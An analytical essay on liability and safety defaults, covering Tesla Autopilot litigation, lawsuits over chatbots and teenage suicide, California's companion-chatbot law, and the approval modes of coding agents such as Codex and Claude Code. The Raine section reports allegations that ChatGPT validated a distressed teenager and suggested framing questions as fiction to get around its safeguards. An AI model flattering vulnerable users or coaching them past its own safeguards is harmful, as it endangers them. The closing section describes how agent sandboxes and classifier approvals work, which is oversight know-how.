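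The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At 62 miles per hour, that would have given him about 11 seconds.

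The two sides disagree about why the car did not brake. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the detections came from "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings could not tell whether Tesla Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or they had failed independently. The manufacturer holds much of the evidence on such questions. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

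### Roads, attention and the name

Autosteer was off by default. A driver had to enable it on the touchscreen while parked, and the car then displayed an instruction at each use to hold the wheel and be ready to take over. This default did little to protect anyone from McGee, who had bought the car partly for its help on his long commute. The plaintiffs focused on what the software allowed once a driver had enabled it.

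They first criticized Tesla for not limiting the roads where Autosteer could be used. Tesla's manual says Autosteer is "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to keep such systems within the conditions they are built for, which engineers call the operational design domain. The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order changes, and Tesla did not respond to the recommendation.

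Tesla had therefore written a deployment condition into the manual but left it to drivers to follow. Tesla argues that a geofence, which confines software to approved locations, would have helped little because its camera-based system followed lane markings rather than maps. But the 45-mile-per-hour cap suggests the software could already distinguish Card Sound Road from a highway, and it could presumably have used the same information to keep Autosteer off.

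The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla monitored drivers' attention poorly. The software measured turning force on the steering wheel, and Marquette's account describes owners defeating this check with an orange or a water bottle. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout" and lost the use of Autopilot, but could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many less than ten minutes apart, and one came on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

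Tesla points out that the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. This supports its argument that he was in control, but it also illustrates the plaintiffs' complaint, because he was attentive by the software's only measure while he was reaching for the floor.

The third target was the impression Tesla gave of the product. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that cars using Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. McGee testified that he thought of the software as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

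The evidence that the name misled people was weaker. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. McGee said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy, and he accepted that stopping at the sign was his job. But a driver can know that he is responsible and still expect the car to catch his mistakes, and that expectation makes it tempting to reach for a phone.

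### Misuse that a manufacturer can foresee

Judge Beth Bloom let two of the plaintiffs' four claims, defective design and failure to warn, go to trial. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said.

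Florida allows plaintiffs to prove a design defect through either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Under Florida's version of the first test, a product must perform as safely as consumers expect when someone uses it as intended or misuses it in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee ("foreseeable misuse"). People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair should hold a standing adult even if a label says not to stand on it, but the maker need not prepare for someone who stacks three chairs to reach a roof. In a case Tesla cites, a Florida appeals court said a manufacturer is not liable for "every possible, creative misuse".

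McGee ignored the manual, but using driver assistance on the wrong kind of road or looking away while driving is predictable misuse. Tesla knew of the danger from the 2016 crash and the NTSB's recommendation, and its software had recorded McGee's inattention. The defence law firm WSHB expects plaintiffs to keep framing such cases as foreseeable misuse rather than operator error. Families have also brought design claims against chatbot makers.

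Tesla's warnings did not end the case either. Bloom held that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The manual did, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a claim that it was inadequate. Bloom left the question to the jury because the plaintiffs argued that the electronic manual was hard to get to, which could make Tesla responsible for McGee's failure to read it. A vendor may therefore get little protection from putting its most important limit in a document few users open.

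### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla owes its share of the compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiffs' losses, and all of the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

| Award | Jury's total | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
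| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **About $329 million** | **About $243 million** |

McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

The victims' being bystanders mattered a great deal. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that in most states a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would have collected nothing. If the same design injured a careless driver and a stranger in one crash, perhaps only the stranger could recover damages from Tesla. Damages therefore give a carmaker less reason to protect its customers from their own inattention than to protect other people from it.

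### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding, he admitted that he would have avoided the collision if he had been watching, and his foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from speeding. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

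Bloom answered that an injury can have several causes, and that Tesla's design only had to be a substantial one. The plaintiffs argued that the software made McGee complacent. Without Autosteer, a driver who bends to the floor at 62 miles per hour has to hold the lane without looking, and many would leave the phone where it fell. Nobody can be sure McGee would have, and Cummings admitted that any opinion on whether he would still have been holding his phone was speculative. But the plaintiffs only had to show that the design probably contributed, and the jury's inference that it did seems reasonable.

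McGee's foot on the accelerator is also less decisive than it sounds, because he never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent of the way down and Autopilot went on steering. By contrast, the NTSB found in July 2026 that a driver who crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman had fully pressed the pedal, which "overrode" Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

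Tesla's other main argument is that the law did not require it to add features that hardly any car had. By its count, more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019. Only one, the Cadillac CT6, used a geofence, and its system was designed for hands-free driving. Four monitored drivers with cameras. Industry guidance left drivers to decide when and where to use systems like Tesla's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supporting Tesla, argues that ordinary buyers would not have expected the missing features. It also says some would have created new risks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision.

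This argument is strongest on emergency braking. Tesla says that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars found none that could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed, and that the plaintiffs never identified one. The argument is weaker on roads, because the Cadillac shows that a carmaker could confine its software to suitable ones, even if the two systems differed. It is also weaker on strikeouts, because a longer suspension would have needed no new sensor. Under Florida law, juries must consider the "state of the art" when the car was made, but the statute defines this by scientific and technical knowledge and other circumstances of the time. If common practice decided the question, an entire industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same cheap precaution.

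Tesla and the Chamber also warn that verdicts like this one will make manufacturers abandon safety features. That would be a serious loss, although two of the plaintiffs' proposed changes would have kept the feature and limited its use. Restricting it to certain roads would also deprive attentive drivers of steering help on roads like Card Sound Road. Tesla says the plaintiffs never showed that geofencing would make driving safer overall. Settling that would require comparing the crashes the feature prevents among careful drivers with the crashes complacent drivers cause while using it, on the same kinds of road.

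The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in cases against carmakers its courts require a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over a similar Autopilot crash. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because her court had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it.

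The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times what Tesla owes in compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver assistance died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, but its sponsor could file it again.

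### The recall of December 2023

Before the jury's verdict, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle safety and can order recalls, concluded that Tesla Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It said the system's "weak usage controls" did not match the large share of the driving that the software took over. It also called the name misleading because the name suggests that the driver is not in control.

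Tesla responded with a voluntary recall in December 2023 and changed the alerts through a software update. Cummings thought the new rules would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee's record would probably have got him suspended from using Autopilot that day. If she was right, a stricter penalty for inattention could have prevented the crash without limiting the roads where Autopilot could be used. She was testifying for the plaintiffs, though, and their other expert did not rely on the recall.

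The update did not confine Tesla Autopilot or Autosteer to the roads for which Tesla had designed them. NHTSA then opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate. It told Tesla of 20 crashes since the update, 14 of them involving front-end collisions or drivers disengaging the system by accident. The recall therefore did not end the problem, but determining whether it reduced the problem would require crash rates per mile on comparable roads before and after the update.

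More alerts may not be enough, because drivers can learn to satisfy an alert without paying attention, much as people using AI agents can slip into approving requests without reading them. A suspension is harder to ignore, provided the driver can't cancel it by shifting into park.

A software update can reach cars that customers already own, so it is a quick remedy once the regulator and the company agree on what to change. That agreement came slowly, with the recall issued about seven years after the 2016 crash and more than four and a half years after the one in Key Largo. Tesla, citing a 2020 letter, contends that NHTSA had rejected the NTSB's recommendations. Because no binding rule governed where driver assistance may operate, the company could offer a remedy that did not change its policy on which roads Autopilot could be used on.

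### California and the word "Autopilot"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", the latter being its more advanced driver-assistance package. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive and threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so the suspension did not go ahead.

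The case took about three and a half years and produced a clear result on the name. The threat to interrupt sales worked because California is a very large market. But the department was enforcing an advertising rule, and a new name does not change which roads the software works on or how it checks the driver's attention. The new name may make future buyers more cautious, but people who bought their cars under the old name may still expect what it suggested.

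Private lawsuits over the marketing have had mixed results. In February 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Model S, with Tesla Autopilot on, hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 miles per hour. The Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026) says that in May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, before a jury trial.

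The law on marketing and the law on design protect different people. The Mendoza family could pursue a claim over Tesla's statements because the driver, who died, could have relied on them. Benavides's estate could not, but the driver's share of the fault did not weaken its design claim in the same way.

Buyers who were never in a crash have had less success. In August 2025 a federal judge let some of them sue as a group over Tesla's claims about self-driving. Tesla argued that its manuals and contracts made clear that the technology only assisted the driver, but the judge was not persuaded that this made the marketing claims unimportant to buyers (Tushnet 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). The Ninth Circuit undid the class action in October 2026 (Law360's *Transpo Tracker*).

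The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash and produced the largest financial penalty, but it did not order Tesla to change any setting. The recall changed the software's alerts, and the DMV's action changed the advertising. None of the three required Tesla to keep the software off on roads where its own manual says not to use it.

A legislature could directly require vendors to keep an autopilot mode off in any conditions where they tell customers not to use it, provided the system can detect those conditions. The rule would not depend on how capable the software was, and regulators could test compliance by driving the car on a road where the mode should stay off. However, a vendor could escape the rule by deleting the limit from the manual. Liability for failing to warn would discourage that, but a regulator would probably also need the power to set the limit itself.

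## Chatbots and children: design liability and required defaults

Unlike Tesla Autopilot, a chatbot mostly harms people through words, and American law makes it hard to sue over words. Internet companies can rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for injured children have therefore sued over how companies built their products, an approach that Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes as a way around Section 230.

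Autoplay is a simple example. It starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. A platform can switch it off without removing or changing any video, so a court that finds autoplay defective is not judging the content.

Design is harder to separate from speech in a chatbot because the vendor's own model generates the words. A vendor can still add an age check, a time limit or an off switch for memory without rewriting any particular reply, much as a video platform can turn off autoplay without changing its videos. But making a chatbot less flattering requires changing what it says, so a legal claim about flattery comes close to a claim about speech.

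### *Garcia*: when an app counts as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, its two founders, and Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, her complaint alleged that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using the app, and that the app "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even a lover.

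The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, the lack of tools to filter or report indecent content, and human mannerisms that made the characters seem real. In later Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under that test, a missing age check could be a defect and an affectionate message from a character is an expression, but the characters' human mannerisms are hard to classify as either.

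Conway allowed Garcia to rely on the messages, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The messages can therefore be evidence of how a defect caused harm, even if they are not the defect. This reasoning works for the age check, because a 14-year-old whom the app had turned away would not have had the conversations. It works less well for the mannerisms, because that alleged defect consists mostly of the words themselves.

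Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. She still let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". The two positions are in tension, because that right matters only if the output is speech.

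Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the free-market think tank AEI, argues that it "misses the mark". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the court's analysis cursory and points out that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

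The critics' argument is strong for the messages, because readers understand them as language regardless of who or what wrote them. It is weaker for the age check, which limits who can use the product but still lets the characters produce the same words for adults.

No higher court reviewed the ruling. As FIRE notes, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court papers do not disclose. ABC 17 News counted four other cases in the settlement. Conway's order does not bind other judges, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

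### *Raine*: memory, flattery and broken terms

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, in what Courthouse News calls the first known wrongful death suit against the company. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

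The Raines say OpenAI knew that GPT-4o would endanger vulnerable users by remembering past interactions, mimicking empathy and validating whatever they told it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). They allege that memory was on by default and that Adam left it on. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened. If so, OpenAI recorded the danger signs and did little about them, much as Tesla did with George McGee's strikeouts.

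The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family wants mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. The age and parental requirements would apply whatever the chatbot wrote. The automatic ending would depend on the subject of the conversation, and it could cut off a frightened teenager in a crisis. Connecting the teenager to a crisis line would reduce that risk.

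OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI's terms required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Adam got past some of the safeguards by presenting his questions as fiction, although the family alleges that ChatGPT suggested this.

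These terms are usage commitments, but OpenAI had done little to enforce them before the harm and was using them afterwards as a defence. California courts, like Florida's in *Benavides*, expect manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring an age rule nobody checks is easy to foresee. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, and Adam's parents are suing partly in their own right.

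The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, because it suggests that the safeguards worked some of the time. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a teenager who returns to a chatbot every night is likely to have.

By early December 2026, no verdict had been reported in *Raine*, and the litigation around it had grown. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June. A coordinated proceeding in California state court, number 5431, brings together many of the private suits. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed several of the October complaints, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

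The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, citing the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They do not have to show that a chatbot is a product. But as with California's action over the name "Autopilot", OpenAI could change its claims without changing its settings.

### Autoplay and endless scroll before a jury

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harm that Instagram and YouTube did to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM or Kaley. She testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, her lawyers blamed the endless feed, autoplay and notifications, and had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. The jurors were instructed to disregard the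 content of the posts and videos she had seen.

Jurors found that Meta and YouTube each knew their platforms could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn adequately of the danger (Euronews, 2026). They awarded the plaintiff $6 million, assigning $4.2 million (70 per cent) to Meta and $1.8 million to YouTube. Snapchat and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

The jurors divided the damages by company, not by feature, so the harm from autoplay alone can't be estimated from the award. The verdict also did not require either company to switch autoplay off. The damages are tiny for Meta and Google, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and a series of awards could make it expensive to keep offering children an endless feed.

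Google said it would appeal and argued that the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform rather than a social media site (Good Morning America). An appeal could also test whether jurors can separate an endless feed from its content. People presumably wouldn't get hooked on a feed of dull videos, so the content contributes to the harm even when the claim is about the scrolling.

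Meta had also lost a child safety case in New Mexico the day before the Los Angeles verdict, and the jury there set the amount it must pay at $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general in what Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark agreement.

A judge in *Raine* could not use the Los Angeles instruction unchanged, because strangers made the videos Kaley watched, while OpenAI's model produced the replies Adam read. The family's complaint about validation concerns those replies. The instruction would fit the claims about age checks and parental controls much better.

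### California's law on companion chatbots

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The statute excludes customer-service bots, video game bots that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT may qualify, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not how the vendor markets it.

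The duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users in California.

| Section of the code | What the operator must do | Users covered |
|---|---|---|
| 22602(a) | Disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled | All |
| 22602(b) | Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services | All |
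| 22602(c)(1) | Disclose that the user is talking to AI, whether or not anyone would be misled | Known minors |
| 22602(c)(2) | By default, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors |
| 22602(c)(3) | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors |
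| 22603 | From July 2027, report crisis referrals and protocols to the state each year | All |
| 22604 | Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The duties add to existing law, so an operator that shows every reminder on time can still face a design claim like Garcia's.

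The protocol is the strongest requirement, because an operator without one is barred from letting its chatbot talk to users. The break reminder is much weaker, because three hours is a long time for a child to talk to a chatbot. Character.AI had already announced a one-hour reminder in December 2024. Reminders that the characters are not real also have an unpromising history. While Setzer was using Character.AI, it displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

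The duties for minors also apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, so a vendor that never asks users their age has fewer duties than one that checks. Another California statute, AB 1043, addresses this from January 2027 by requiring operating systems to send apps a signal of the user's age range. As enacted in 2025, it treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing that range.

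On the same day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. That test was close to a capability rule, and no vendor can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. SB 243 instead requires steps that a vendor can carry out and a regulator can check.

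A vendor could challenge these duties on speech grounds, as RealPage challenged New York's rent software law. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a different California statute, which set defaults for children's social media accounts. It let the state require private accounts by default but blocked a default that hid the number of "likes", because it regarded that rule as a restriction on content. Crisis referrals and reminders also contain words the state wants a company to display, so they are more exposed to challenge than a privacy setting.

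### Public accounts and Europe's rule on defaults

The European Union has had a general rule about defaults since 2018. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Its first paragraph requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems. Its second requires them to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. They may not open a person's data to an indefinite number of people unless that person acts to allow it.

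TikTok's settings for children broke the rule, and in September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the company €345 million over its practices in the last five months of 2020. Accounts belonging to users aged 13 to 17 were public by default, so anyone could see their videos. During registration a child could choose "Go Private" or "Skip", and skipping left the account public. The regulator also criticised Family Pairing, which let an adult link to a child's account without TikTok checking that the adult was a parent.

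A design claim requires an injury, but in the Irish case the public setting was itself the violation. The regulator therefore did not have to show that a stranger had contacted a particular child or that any child had been injured.

But the remedy was slow. The fine came more than two and a half years after TikTok made accounts for under-16s private by default in January 2021, and the company said most of the criticisms concerned settings it had already changed. It challenged the decision in court.

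Article 25 covers only personal data, so it does not apply to autoplay or flattery unless they depend on such data. It could apply to a chatbot's memory. A regulator could ask whether a service that helps with homework needs to store a teenager's confessions, and the vendor would reply that remembering is part of the service. The article binds a vendor that sells software to another organisation only if the vendor is a controller. The regulation only encourages other makers of such products to take data protection into account.

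### What vendors changed

OpenAI announced plans for parental controls around the time the Raines sued, and introduced the controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory or voice mode. OpenAI may also alert the parent to signs that the teenager is in acute distress. In January 2026 the company began predicting users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. If the prediction is under 18 or inconclusive, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers by default. An adult can remove these restrictions by proving their age.

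In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat, which had been the app's main purpose, to users under 18 and gave them features such as interactive stories instead. It also introduced its own age-checking model.

Parental controls that a family has to set up reach few children. Snap's chief executive told the Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2 per cent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Meta placed teenagers in restricted Instagram accounts automatically and required those under 16 to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings. It reported in 2025 that 97 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. The gap is very large, although the comparison is rough because the products differ and the permission rule made Meta's default harder to leave.

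A safety default may fail to protect children even if it stays on. In September 2025, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and advocacy groups published tests of 47 Instagram safety features for teenagers. They judged 30 ineffective or no longer available and found that only eight worked fully. Meta disputed the findings.

Age prediction has a different weakness, which is that it misclassifies some users. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, software that identifies 90 per cent of minors and mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and leave ten minors with the adult version. Treating uncertain cases as minors would catch some of those ten, but more adults would have to prove their age with an identity document or a photograph of their face.

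In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. These tests measure the model's replies, and the improvement came from training, not from a default setting. There seems to be no public evidence yet on whether age prediction or Character.AI's restrictions reduced harm. To assess that, researchers would need to know how many teenagers the systems missed and how many moved to a chatbot with fewer limits.

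### What a judgment against Character.AI would be worth

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The chief executive cited "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself called its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

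Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle, won the auction for the Character.ai app in early December with a bid of over $32 million, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A bankruptcy judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

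Together the sales would bring in about $45 million in cash. Suppose a jury had awarded an injured family $243 million, the sum Tesla owes in *Benavides*, and other unsecured creditors were owed $77 million. If costs and secured lenders took $5 million, the remaining $40 million would pay 12.5 cents for each dollar of unsecured debt, and the family would receive about $30 million, plus any insurance payout.

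A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A $50 million verdict and a $500 million verdict may have the same effect on a start-up with few assets.

One answer is to sue a richer company further up the supply chain. Conway let Garcia's claims against Google continue partly because Google had decided in 2021 not to release the model that preceded Character.AI, after employees warned that users might read too much meaning into its text. She thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a court at that stage cannot consider what Google did afterwards to correct the problem. Google can afford a large award, but Character Technologies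 chose the app's settings for children.

The sale could also let a buyer run the same app without owing anything for harm that happened before the purchase. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

The attorneys general of 42 states and territories moved to block Character.AI's bankruptcy sale over children's privacy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that they say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer. That protects only children it has identified as minors, so the account of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still be transferred. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy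 Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, which may derive from data the company had no right to collect.

SB 243 would apply to the new owner from the first day, because it covers whoever makes a companion chatbot available in California. But it does not require the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which Character.AI adopted voluntarily. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the app's safety standards, but it could allow teenagers to use open-ended chat again unless the sale terms or a court order prevent it.

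## AI agents: which actions need approval by default

AI agents can delete files, send messages and spend money as well as write text, so their most important default setting is which of those actions they can take without a person's approval. Two leading coding agents, which write and run software for their users, now have different defaults. OpenAI's Codex needs the user's approval to do anything outside a restricted part of the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code used to need approval for almost every change, but since August 2026 a second AI model has made most of the approval decisions by default.

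### From a request to an action

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program around the model checks the action against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or prompts the user for approval. The outcome goes back to the model, which proposes the next step.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The table shows how the two products would handle each step, based on Anthropic's *Permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

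| Step | Claude Code, manual mode (the old default) | Claude Code, auto mode (the current default) | Codex, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the page's code | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the code | Asks the user | Runs | Runs |
| Run the project's tests | Asks the user | Second model checks | Runs in the sandbox |
| Download a component the project already lists | Asks the user | Second model checks and normally allows it | Asks the user |
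| Put the new page live | Asks the user | Second model blocks it unless the user specifically asked | Asks the user |

Codex relies on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can work without asking, but cannot reach the internet or change files outside the project. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, judges whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

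Both products also have autopilot modes that remove much more. Claude Code's bypass mode turns off the approval prompts and the classifier but keeps a few safeguards, such as a check on catastrophic deletions. Codex's "full access" mode removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Codex also has a milder option, auto-review, which keeps the sandbox but sends requests to leave it to a second agent instead of the user.

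OpenAI promised in 2025 that ChatGPT's agent, which browses the web, "requests permission before taking actions of consequence", but the promise leaves OpenAI to decide which actions are consequential. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes the promise as typical of the industry's faith in human oversight.

### Who can change the default

A Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke. A settings file inside a project cannot turn on auto mode or bypass mode, so downloading someone else's code does not loosen a developer's permissions. An employer's administrator can set the default for the whole organisation and disable either mode.

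OpenAI makes its looser modes slightly harder to reach. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable auto-review and full access in the settings before either appears in the permissions menu, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*. Its *Auto-review* explains that an employer's instructions to the reviewing agent take precedence over the user's. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, which turns auto-review on but requires the sandbox, ruling out full access.

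Vendors have the most power over users who never open the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default on 7 August, and it took effect for individual and team plans a week later. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. No law required the old default, so Anthropic could drop it with a week's notice.

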